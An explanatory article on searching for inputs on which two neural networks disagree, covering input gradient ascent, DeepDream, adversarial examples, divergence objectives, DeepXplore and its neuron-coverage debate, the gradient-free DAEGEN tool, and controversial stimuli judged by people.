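# Finding where two neural networks differ by searching for inputs on which they disagree

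## How an input can be optimised to separate two networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Developers usually compare two networks by running both on a fixed collection of test inputs and counting correct answers. Two networks can get the same score and still give different answers on other inputs. Disagreement search looks for such inputs by holding the weights of both networks fixed and changing the input a little at a time so that the two outputs move apart.

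Researchers have run such searches on three kinds of pair. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained independently for the same job. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared an image generator before and after its weights were changed to teach it a new object or remove a concept. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs of the same weights at different numerical precisions, so that one run rounded numbers more coarsely than the other.

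### Why random tests are not enough

An alternative to optimising an input is to run both networks on random inputs until they disagree. If they disagree on one input in a million, the probability that N random inputs miss every disagreement is (1 − 0.000001)^N, which is about 0.90 for N = 100,000. Reducing that probability to 5% takes roughly three million inputs.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ordinary program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef, one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values. Their neural network example is a classifier that mistakes a face for a car when the face has a red nose. Few photographs show faces with red noses, so a random sample will probably never trigger the error. Unlike the ordinary program, the network has a gradient that a search can follow.

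### The gradient with respect to the input

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, one for each pixel (or three, in colour), and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes, the classifier can use a simpler function, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5.

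Nearly every operation between pixels and scores has a known derivative, so the chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output backwards, gives the rate at which any output changes with any number feeding into it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, adjusting them to reduce the error on a fixed example. To optimise an input, one keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels to adjust the image. Pei and colleagues point out that the backward pass is much the same, with constant and variable swapped.

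The gradient with respect to the input has exactly one entry per input number, so for an image it has the shape of an image and can simply be added to one. If J(x) is the quantity to increase, each step is

x ← x + η ∇ₓJ(x)

where η is the step size. This is gradient ascent on the input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the rule in this form for a single neuron, and note that it can be expected to reach only a local maximum: a point better than its surroundings, with no guarantee that nothing better exists further off. The result depends on where the search starts.

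### Feature visualisation and DeepDream

Input optimisation came into use as a way to study a single network. In feature visualisation, an image is optimised until a chosen part of the network responds strongly, to see what that part detects. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a version that starts from random noise and uses gradient steps to increase an objective. The objective may be the activation of one neuron, the activation of a channel (the same detector repeated at every position in the image), or the logit of a class such as "banana". Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 gradient steps.

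Optimised images can reveal flaws in what a network has learned that don't show up in its test score. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised noise towards "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with arms attached. They guessed that every dumbbell in the network's training images had someone lifting it.

On its own, though, the procedure mostly produces noise. Fleuret's *Optimizing inputs* shows high-frequency patterns that strongly excite the units for "bathtub" and "lipstick" but look like neither. He explains this by noting that a classifier learns to tell classes apart, which doesn't require it to model how likely an image is to exist. For example, a person who is three metres tall is more likely to be a man than one who is two metres tall, yet almost no man is three metres tall. Choosing the height that maximises the probability of being a man therefore gives an unrealistic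 height.

Regularisation here means anything that discourages unnatural images. Fleuret maximises f(x) − h(x), where h(x) penalises excess fine detail. Olah and colleagues sort the options into three families. The first penalises high frequencies or blurs them away, which also suppresses some legitimate edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third uses a learned model of real images, such as an image generator, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) did in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. A learned model gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which features came from the network under study and which from the learned model.

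DeepDream, Google's form of the technique from 2015, changes the start and the objective. The start is usually a photograph, and the objective is the response of a whole layer, whatever that layer happens to be detecting. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial, reduces it to a short loop:

1. Run the photograph through the network and average the activations in each chosen layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the sum of those averages with respect to the pixels, and rescale it to a standard size.
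3. Add a hundredth of the rescaled gradient to the image, and clip any pixel that has left the permitted range.
4. Repeat, then enlarge the image by 30% and do it all again, so that patterns form at several scales.

A cloud that faintly resembles a bird weakly activates the network's bird detectors. DeepDream then changes the image to make the cloud more birdlike, which activates them more strongly. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Deep Dream*, explains this as the rich getting richer. He sets the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the layer's own activations, so the strongest activations have the most influence on how the image changes. This is the exact gradient of half the sum of the squared activations, although he calls it a hack and "not the gradient at all". Olah and colleagues list the squared layer as the DeepDream objective.

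### Adversarial examples

If the same loop starts from a photograph and maximises the network's error on it, the result is an adversarial example, an altered input that the network gets wrong even though it often looks identical to the original. Fleuret did this to a picture of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, and by the seventh step the classifier labelled it "sundial". The final alteration was about 1% of the image's overall magnitude.

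He then drew 1,000 random alterations twice as large, and none changed the label. This is a measurable example of the problem with random testing. Inputs that produce wrong answers lie very close to the photograph, but in so few directions that random alterations miss them, while following the gradient finds one in a handful of steps.

An input can be optimised without gradients. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an attack on a digit classifier that uses only the network's answers. The attack gradually makes an image of a 6 look more like an 8 while keeping the network's answer at 6. According to the textbook, methods that can use the gradient are more efficient.

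### From one network to two

The same method can compare two networks if J(x) uses a difference between their responses instead of the response of one network. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the computer runs the backward pass through both networks and combines the results.

*Input Generation III*, a page of experiments with image classifiers, optimises an image to increase the logit of one class in ResNet minus the logit of the same class in GoogLeNet (both are standard classifiers of everyday photographs). For "go-kart" the image exaggerated the roll-over bars, which appear in ResNet's visualisation of the class but not in GoogLeNet's. For "french horn" it exaggerated the players. For most other classes the image hardly differed from what ResNet alone would have produced. The page tentatively attributes this to lowering a class's logit giving the search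 too little information to shape an image. The difference in logits can also increase while both networks become more confident in the same answer, as long as the first logit grows faster than the second.

An ordinary adversarial example can fool two networks without separating them. *AdvFunMatch* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a large "teacher" network and a smaller "student" trained to imitate it. An adversarial example made using the student moved both networks away from the right class to nearly the same wrong probabilities. Maximising the divergence between the two outputs instead produced what the paper calls a mismatched example, on which the networks diverge. The gap grew considerably when the gradient flowed through the teacher as well as the student. With both gradients, two steps opened a wider gap than ten steps of the usual attack. This makes sense because the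 teacher's output also changes as the image changes, so a search that treats that output as fixed is using an outdated target.

### The common difference objectives

Ideally, the search would maximise disagreement itself, which is 1 if the two networks give different labels and 0 if they give the same one. But this quantity is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundaries, so it has no useful gradient. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) uses smooth surrogates for this reason. The objectives below are all smooth enough for gradient ascent. In them, f_c(x) and g_c(x) are the probabilities that networks f and g give to class c.

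**Signed difference of class probabilities.** J(x) = f_c(x) − λ·g_c(x).

Pei and colleagues start from an input that both networks put in class c, and this objective rewards keeping f's confidence in c high while lowering g's. The constant λ sets how much weight goes on lowering g's confidence. Because the objective treats the two networks differently, a thorough search also runs it with f and g swapped. The objective does not require g to become confident in another class, whereas a smooth minimum of the two networks' confidence in two different classes does. With λ = 1 it cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when f gives c a probability of 1 and g gives it a probability of 0, which closes the loophole left by using raw logits.

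**Absolute difference of outputs.** J(x) = Σᵢ |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)|, summed over all outputs.

This measure increases when the networks' outputs move apart on any class, in either direction, so it suits a search that isn't targeting a particular error. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) applies it to logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can be far apart by this measure and still give the same answers. The measure can also compare internal values instead of final outputs. Laria and colleagues sum the absolute differences between internal maps that record which parts of a picture each word of the prompt affects. They preferred absolute to squared differences because the results were more stable and pointed more sharply to particular words.

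**KL divergence.** J(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · log(fᵢ(x)/gᵢ(x)).

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Wu and colleagues maximise it, which favours above all inputs where g gives almost no probability to a class that f gives a substantial probability. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If f gives a class 0.5 and g gives it 0.001, and both put the remainder on the same other class, KL(f‖g) is 2.76 and KL(g‖f) is 0.69.

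*TabKD* (2026), which also uses KL divergence to generate inputs on which a student fails to match its teacher, says that KL gives extra weight to uncertain regions near the decision boundary. This is true for equal gaps in logits, but the reverse is true for equal gaps in probability. The divergence between 0.50 and 0.51 is 0.0002, while between 0.01 and 0.02 it is 0.0031, about sixteen times as much. So a KL search may well end on an input where the networks differ mainly on a class to which both assign a low probability.

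Two variants of the KL divergence address some of its weaknesses. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two. It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2, and stays stable when the distributions barely overlap. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) divides the KL divergence between two language models by the sum of their entropies (entropy measures how undecided a distribution is), so disagreements between confident predictions count for more. That work scored existing text and did not search for new inputs. Its printed examples of high-scoring disagreements concern formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around a formula, which shows that a large divergence need not be an interesting one.

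The choice of disagreement measure matters most when the two networks are nearly alike, as they may well be after a small change or a change of precision. KL divergence is at its minimum where the outputs are equal, and it is almost flat nearby. The absolute difference has a kink where the outputs are equal, but its slope does not shrink as they get closer. Truong and colleagues argue that, as one network approaches the other, the gradient of KL divergence with respect to the image therefore becomes small compared with that of the absolute difference. In their experiments, the absolute difference gave better results.

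### A worked example with two variables

Let the input be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the models be

f(x) = σ(2x₁)  and  g(x) = σ(2x₁ + 0.5x₂).

Model g uses x₂ to some extent, and model f ignores it. Suppose x₂ always lies between −0.2 and 0.2 in real data. The objective is the signed difference g − f, and the search starts at (0, 0), where both models output 0.5.

The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 0.25. Along x₁ each model therefore changes at a rate of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the two rates cancel. Along x₂ model g changes at 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and f not at all. The gradient is (0, 0.125), so the first step moves only x₂. The search has gone straight to the one variable that the models treat differently. (With KL divergence it would not have moved: the outputs coincide at this point and the gradient is exactly zero. Even after a nudge to x₂ = 0.01 the slope is only about 0.0006, two hundred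 times smaller.)

At (0, 0.2), the edge of the real data, g − f is 0.025. No point within the data's range gives a noticeably larger difference. The models give different labels there only if x₁ is within 0.05 of zero.

But the objective doesn't refer to the data, so the search continues. As x₂ grows, the gradient also starts to lower x₁, and the path bends towards the line x₁ = −x₂/8, where the difference is greatest for any given x₂. The point (−2.5, 20) is on that line. There f has a logit of −5 and outputs 0.007, g has a logit of +5 and outputs 0.993, and the difference is about 0.987. The difference keeps rising slowly towards 1 for as long as the search runs.

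The search correctly finds that the two formulas differ in their use of x₂. But the result at the extreme point is wrong by a factor of about forty as a forecast of how the models will behave in use, because x₂ = 20 is a hundred times beyond anything in the data. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the models were trained on or will meet. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer make the same objection about images in *Differencing Neural Networks*. Two versions of a network may well give different outputs on random noise, but such noise is unlikely to turn up in practice.

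With two variables, it is easy to keep the search within the permitted region. Projected gradient ascent, which *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes as the standard approach, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point after every step. If the region is a box, this means clipping each coordinate to its limits, and the search above would stop at x₂ = 0.2 with a difference of 0.025. Images also have a box, since every pixel must lie between 0 and 255, but that box contains pure noise as well as photographs. Wu and colleagues keep the search within a small distance of a real image, which rules out noise but also every difference that lies further away. Limits on single pixels cannot separate plausible images from the rest, so searching more widely among realistic images requires an image prior, which is a constraint or generator that can.

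## DeepXplore: using disagreement to test software for driving and malware detection

Testing a program takes an input and an oracle, which is software testers' term for a way to tell whether the output is right. An oracle for a sorting function is easy to write, because anyone can check that a list is in order. It is much harder to write one for a C compiler, because working out what the compiled program should do takes something like a second compiler. Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same input to two or more programs that are meant to do the same job and treating a mismatch in their outputs as a sign of a fault. Testers have used it on C compilers, Java virtual machines, PDF viewers and the code that checks websites' security certificates.

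The oracle problem is even worse for neural networks, because nobody has written down the correct output for every input. Testers usually have people label the test data instead, which is slow and sometimes barely possible. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. Their system, DeepXplore, replaces the human labeller with other networks trained for the same task.

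### What a disagreement proves

If an input has exactly one correct label and two networks label it differently, at least one of them is wrong. This holds even if nobody knows the correct label. But the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which network is wrong, and when Pei and colleagues need a label, they take a majority vote.

The argument also fails if the input has no single correct answer. A picture of pure static is neither a goldfish nor a bagpipe, so a disagreement between two networks about it reveals little. Two slightly different steering angles may both keep the car on the road, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

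Differential testing also misses any error that all the networks share, such as mistaking a white lorry for sky. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. However, the networks they tested are not very independent. The three digit classifiers belong to one family of designs and learned from the same 60,000 images, and two of the three photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are versions of one design with different numbers of layers. Such networks could easily share mistakes. So even when every input is meaningful, the number of disagreements is only a lower bound on the number of inputs that at least one network gets wrong.

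### The algorithm

DeepXplore needs at least two networks, and Pei and colleagues used three at a time. The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed, which is an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class c.
2. Pick one network at random to be the odd one out. Call it network j.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
4. Modify the gradient so that the step will respect the constraints on realistic inputs, then take the step.
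5. If network j now gives a different label from the others, save the input and move on to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The whole process ends when the saved inputs have activated a chosen share of the networks' neurons. The objective is

J(x) = Σ_{k≠j} pₖ(x) − λ₁·pⱼ(x) + λ₂·aₙ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to the seed's class c, and aₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no saved input has activated yet.

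The first two terms are the signed difference of class probabilities introduced earlier, extended to more than two networks. With three networks and λ₁ = 1, these terms add up to 1 if all three are certain of class c, and approach 2 as network j's probability of c falls to zero while the others stay certain.

Pei and colleagues added the last term because they worried that a search for disagreement alone would keep finding the same flaw through slightly different inputs. They wanted to measure how much of a network a set of tests had exercised, much as code coverage measures the share of a program's lines that tests run. Code coverage itself doesn't help here, because a network runs nearly the same lines of code whatever the input. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for every network they tested.

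DeepXplore therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. A neuron is activated when its output exceeds a threshold. If a picture of a red car activates five out of eight neurons, the coverage is 0.625. The same ten random inputs that ran all the code never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

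Without further limits, the search could produce inputs that are just noise, so DeepXplore restricts what each step may change. The restrictions depend on the kind of data.

DeepXplore has three constraints for images. The lighting constraint brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average gradient. The occlusion constraint changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, as if something were covering part of the lens. The third constraint, which later studies call blackout, darkens several tiny squares to imitate dirt.

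The lighting constraint simplifies the search because the seed image can only be made brighter or darker, and the gradient only determines which. In one of the paper's examples, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

The malware detectors take each Android app as a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features. DeepXplore may change only the features that come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it wants, so the app's code stays the same. It may add entries but never delete them, so the app keeps every permission it needs. In one case, adding three entries, one of them for Bluetooth, made a detector mark a malicious app as benign.

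This constraint makes the Android results more convincing than the image results. A malicious app with an extra line in its manifest is still malicious, so the correct label is known. But a photograph's original label may no longer be correct after repeated changes of brightness.

### What DeepXplore found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three on each of five datasets. For each network, the table shows how many inputs they found, starting from 2,000 random seeds, on which it disagreed with the other two. It also shows the average time to find the first such input on a laptop, across five step sizes.

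| Data | Networks | Disagreements found | Seconds to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.19–0.65 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06–9.3 |
| Driving video (Udacity) | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.50–0.55 |
| PDF files (Contagio/VirusTotal) | Three malware detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.16–0.22 |
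| Android apps (Drebin) | Three malware detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 7.65 |

The image counts all come from the lighting constraint. For photographs, changing the brightness produced nearly one disagreement per seed between classifiers that were among the best of their time. The paper's abstract gives an average of one input found per second for all the networks, but the Android searches took several times as long.

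Pei and colleagues found that DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial examples.

DeepXplore also used the generated inputs to improve the networks. It added 100 generated digits, labelled by majority vote, to the training set of each LeNet and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images. The experiment covered only the digit classifiers, which are tiny by today's standards (LeNet-1 has 52 neurons).

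Another experiment used disagreement to trace a difference between two networks to its cause. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They then searched for images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, and found the training images most similar to them. This correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The task was easier because the experimenters knew which two digits to look for.

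The search gets harder as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with altered copies of itself and counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps. When they differed by 100 images it took 616, and when they differed by one it found nothing in 1,000 steps. When the copy had one more filter (a small pattern detector) in each layer, the search took only about 70 steps. So a failed search can mean that the networks are nearly identical, but it doesn't prove that they never disagree.

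### Does neuron coverage help to find faults?

Neuron coverage became the most influential part of the paper, and other researchers soon proposed refinements of it. But there was little evidence that it improved DeepXplore's own search. In three runs on digits, turning on the coverage term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%.

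Pei and colleagues considered this a worthwhile trade-off because the inputs became 7 to 30% more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between the generated images and their seed, which can be large even if the generated images are all alike. The experiment therefore shows that the coverage term pushed images further from real ones, but not whether this exposed different flaws.

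*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the faults that coverage-guided tools were finding. Adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into cells, while natural inputs are sparse in that space. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find them whether or not it also raises coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons to two standard methods for making adversarial examples. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, then checked whether the sets with higher coverage were better.

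They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and fault-finding, measured as the share of altered images that a network got wrong. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or above), and 33 were negative. The average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the new term rose from zero to its maximum. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. In one set with equal numbers of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as 8s, apparently because 8s activate more neurons to begin with.

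This is strong evidence against maximising coverage as a goal in itself, but weaker evidence about DeepXplore, since most of the test sets came from attacks on a single network. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran DeepXplore's published code and found no strong positive correlation there either. They found that many images produced by DeepXplore and by DeepTest, a related tool, were driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept the original steering label. Two networks may well disagree about these images, but neither answer is a driving error. The lighting constraint allows such images because repeatedly adding the same amount to every pixel eventually takes them all to the maximum.

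Harel-Canada and colleagues do not conclude that neuron coverage is useless, and researchers have kept trying to repair it. One 2023 replacement, Neural Coverage, drops the activation threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found a basic problem with it, which is that adding tests can lower the score. They illustrate this with a single neuron. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

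Neural Coverage's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with smaller outputs come first, all four count and the score is 62.5, whereas it stays at 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. DeepXplore's cruder measure avoids this problem because a neuron that has passed the threshold once stays on the list.

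None of this undermines the search for disagreement. With λ₂ = 0 the coverage term disappears, and DeepXplore found more disagreements that way.

### How many of the inputs are meaningful?

The white driving scenes point to a more serious objection, because disagreement implies an error only when the input has a right answer. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, tried to count the inputs that have none. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images of one kind, on the same data as the classifiers. Such a network rebuilds images well only if they resemble its training data. They classed an image as invalid if its score from the autoencoder fell below a threshold chosen to separate digits from pictures of clothing.

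They applied this test to the output of DeepXplore and two other generators, using handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. On average, 42% of the generated inputs were invalid. That average includes DeepConcolic, whose inputs were all invalid.

The share of DeepXplore's generated inputs that were invalid depended heavily on the constraint. On handwritten digits, more than 90% were invalid with the occlusion constraint, compared with less than 1% with blackout. With lighting, 94% were invalid for one network, 63% for another and less than 1% for the remaining two. A constraint that sounds realistic, such as a change in lighting, evidently doesn't guarantee realistic images.

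Invalid inputs also distorted neuron coverage. In one example, DeepXplore's valid inputs covered 69% of LeNet-1's neurons, and including the invalid ones raised this to 81%. A tester trying to maximise coverage would therefore have a reason to keep the invalid inputs.

Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that gradient ascent looked for images that resembled the training data and on which the networks disagreed. This is an early use of an image prior in disagreement search. Starting from 200 seeds per dataset, the number of valid inputs rose from 36 to 191 across the four handwritten-digit networks, and from 85 to 141 across the four house-number networks. The average time to produce a valid input fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so the search could also have scored well by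 finding images that the autoencoder wrongly accepted.

They repeated the count with a different generative model, PixelCNN++, and the results changed greatly. PixelCNN++ rejected every handwritten digit made by DLFuzz, another of the generators, whereas the autoencoder had rejected 36 to 46% of them for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. Both models classified some generated inputs as invalid, but their results differed far too much for the 42% to be a precise estimate.

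*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) argues that such models encode the larger features of an image and easily filter out changes to individual pixels, including changes too small to alter its meaning. A digit with a grey patch in the corner may be unlike anything in the training data and still be legible.

A human judge avoids this problem. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the available labels. The input doesn't have to look realistic, since a distorted picture of a dog can still obviously be a dog. They tested five generators, including DeepXplore, on three classification tasks, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors.

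The automated validators accepted 84% of the inputs and agreed with the human judgments 78% of the time. The 84% is much higher than the 58% implied by Dola and colleagues' figures, but the two studies are hard to compare because Riccio and Tonella included tools that generate images with a learned model or by bending the strokes of a digit. These tools produce more plausible images than tools that alter pixels directly.

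Riccio and Tonella also found that valid inputs did not always keep their seed's label. Suppose the search changes a 4 until people read it as a 9. The image is valid, and if the networks disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. But the network in the minority may be the one that correctly classifies it as a 9, while the majority still classify it as a 4. Retraining on the majority's answer would then teach the networks the wrong label, so a person has to determine the right one.

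### DAEGEN: a search without gradients

DeepXplore needs the weights of every network to compute gradients. A tester who can only send inputs to a commercial system and read the answers cannot use it. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, built a tool called DAEGEN for this situation. It needs only each network's top answer and the confidence attached to it. Its objective is

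J(x′) = |f(x′) − g(x′)| − c·‖x′ − x‖

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and f and g the two networks' outputs. The second term penalises the distance from the original, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty.

DAEGEN uses hill climbing in its simplest form. It picks a pixel at random, gives it a random value and runs both networks. If the objective has increased, it keeps the change; otherwise, it undoes it. It repeats this until the networks disagree or it reaches the query limit, which was 50,000 in the comparison with DeepXplore.

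DAEGEN was faster than DeepXplore, even though one would expect its search to be much slower than following a gradient. On handwritten digits, DAEGEN produced a disagreement from every seed, in 0.4 seconds on average. DeepXplore succeeded on 62 to 83% of seeds, depending on the constraint, and took 5.6 to 7.3 seconds. On driving scenes, DAEGEN always succeeded, while DeepXplore's success rate was 93% with occlusion, 37% with lighting and 7% with blackout.

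Matos Júnior and colleagues also compared DAEGEN with two gradient-free attacks that target one network at a time, checking whether a second network gave a different answer on the inputs the attacks produced. On ImageNet photographs, the attacks made the networks disagree in 73% and 77% of cases, compared with 99% for DAEGEN. This supports searching for disagreement directly, since fooling one network often fools the other too. DAEGEN needed more queries, about 950 per image compared with 559 and 424 for the two attacks.

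The comparison with DeepXplore is weaker evidence about gradients than it seems, because a search with more freedom will find more disagreements. DAEGEN could set any pixel to any value, while DeepXplore could only change the brightness or cover parts of the picture, and it also spent effort on neuron coverage. DAEGEN's freedom also leaves its images speckled with stray pixels, which are easy to see on a small digit but much less noticeable on a large photograph. Riccio and Tonella doubt that such pixel-level changes often occur in practice unless a camera is faulty, and they consider tools that produce these changes more useful for testing security than for testing everyday performance.

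## Images made to divide image classifiers, judged by people

Where a correct label was needed, DeepXplore used the networks' majority vote, which can be wrong. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, asked people instead. They wanted to know which of several image classifiers recognises things most like people do, so human answers were the standard by definition.

A higher test score doesn't show that a network works more like human vision. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network could outscore one that relies on the animals themselves and still work less like human vision. Ordinary test images also rarely separate good models. Two networks that each get 99% of test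 digits right must agree on at least 98% of them, which leaves at most 2% on which a person could agree with one network and not the other.

Golan and colleagues synthesise controversial stimuli, which are inputs that two models classify in clearly incompatible ways. Any answer people give for such an input is evidence against at least one of the models.

### Experiments that separate rival theories

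The idea of testing two models where their predictions differ is older than modern neural networks. Suppose one theory of memory predicts that people still remember a fraction 1/(1 + t) of a word list after t minutes, and another predicts e^(−0.3t). After seven minutes both predict about 12%, so testing people then would barely help tell the theories apart, even with many participants. After one minute the predictions are 50% and 74%, and a fairly small experiment can distinguish them. Statisticians have studied for decades how to choose such measurements. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, cite a 1975 paper by Atkinson and Fedorov on designing experiments to discriminate between two rival models.

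Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, applied the idea to images. Their method compares models that output a single number, such as the perceived quality of a picture. One demonstration compares two measures of distortion in a photograph. Mean squared error averages the squared changes in the pixels, and SSIM compares local structure. Among distorted versions with the same mean squared error, the computer finds the one with the highest SSIM and the one with the lowest. These two pictures are equally good by mean squared error, so if people can easily tell them apart, SSIM has captured something that mean squared error misses. The computer then holds SSIM fixed and finds the pictures with the highest and lowest mean squared error. The better model is the one whose highest- and lowest-scoring pictures are easier for people to tell apart.

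The competition changes a source image in four directions, each time holding one model's output fixed. A controversial stimulus is a single image that moves both models' outputs at once, in opposite directions. Golan and colleagues also extended the approach from models that output a single number to classifiers with many classes, and let the search cover all possible images instead of staying near a photograph.

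In principle, a better way to choose images would be to estimate how much a person's answer to each one would reduce the uncertainty about which model is right, and show the image with the largest expected reduction. Golan and colleagues considered this but decided it would be hard to do for deep networks without strong assumptions. In August 2026 Golan, Kriegeskorte and Heiko Schütt published a review, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), that connects controversial stimuli to this kind of Bayesian experimental design.

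### The controversiality score

Golan and colleagues score an image x for one pair of models, A and B, and one pair of classes, a and b:

c(x) = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability model A assigns to the image containing class a. The score is high only if A detects a but not b, and B detects b but not a.

The score needs four quantities because Golan and colleagues gave every model a separate sigmoid for each class. A model can therefore give a high probability to two digits in one image, or to none, just as a person can see two digits or none. With a softmax, a high probability for one class means the others must be low, so the minimum of p_A(a) and p_B(b) would be enough.

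Suppose the search wants A to detect a 7 and B to detect a 3. The table compares two images with invented probabilities.

| | A: 7 | A: 3 | B: 3 | B: 7 | The four quantities | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.15 | 2.90 | 0.15 |
| Image 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.72 |

In Image 1 both models detect a 7, and B also detects a 3. If a person answers "7", that hardly favours A over B. The sum is still higher for Image 1, because its three large terms make up for the small one. The minimum is far higher for Image 2, because it depends only on the smallest term.

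The minimum is awkward to optimise, though. Its gradient depends only on whichever quantity is currently lowest, so a step that raises that one may lower another, and the search can go back and forth. Sigmoid outputs are also nearly flat close to 0 and 1, which leaves little gradient to follow. So Golan and colleagues optimise a smooth version that uses logits:

c̃(x) = −log Σᵢ e^(−α·lᵢ)

The four values lᵢ are l_A(a), −l_A(b), l_B(b) and −l_B(a), where l is a logit, and changing its sign turns p into 1 − p. All four now contribute to the gradient, and the smallest contributes most. For Image 1 with α = 1, about 95% of the weight is on lowering B's probability of a 7. If the search lowered that probability from 0.85 to 0.10 and left the other three unchanged, the score would rise from 0.15 to 0.90. Golan and colleagues raised α in stages from 1 to 10 to 100, which brings the search closer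 to using the true minimum.

### How people judged the images

Each search began with random noise, so any recognisable shape in the final image must come from the models. A search that starts from a photograph may leave parts of the photograph in place. If the image scored below 0.85, Golan and colleagues tried again from different noise, up to five times. They counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

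For handwritten digits, exact gradients could not be computed for every model, because one of the models runs its own optimisation each time it classifies an image. The search instead estimated the gradient by making each pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker and measuring the change in the score. This is slow, since each of the 784 pixels needs two evaluations. Unexpectedly, with larger changes in brightness, the search got stuck at poor local maxima less often than it did with exact gradients.

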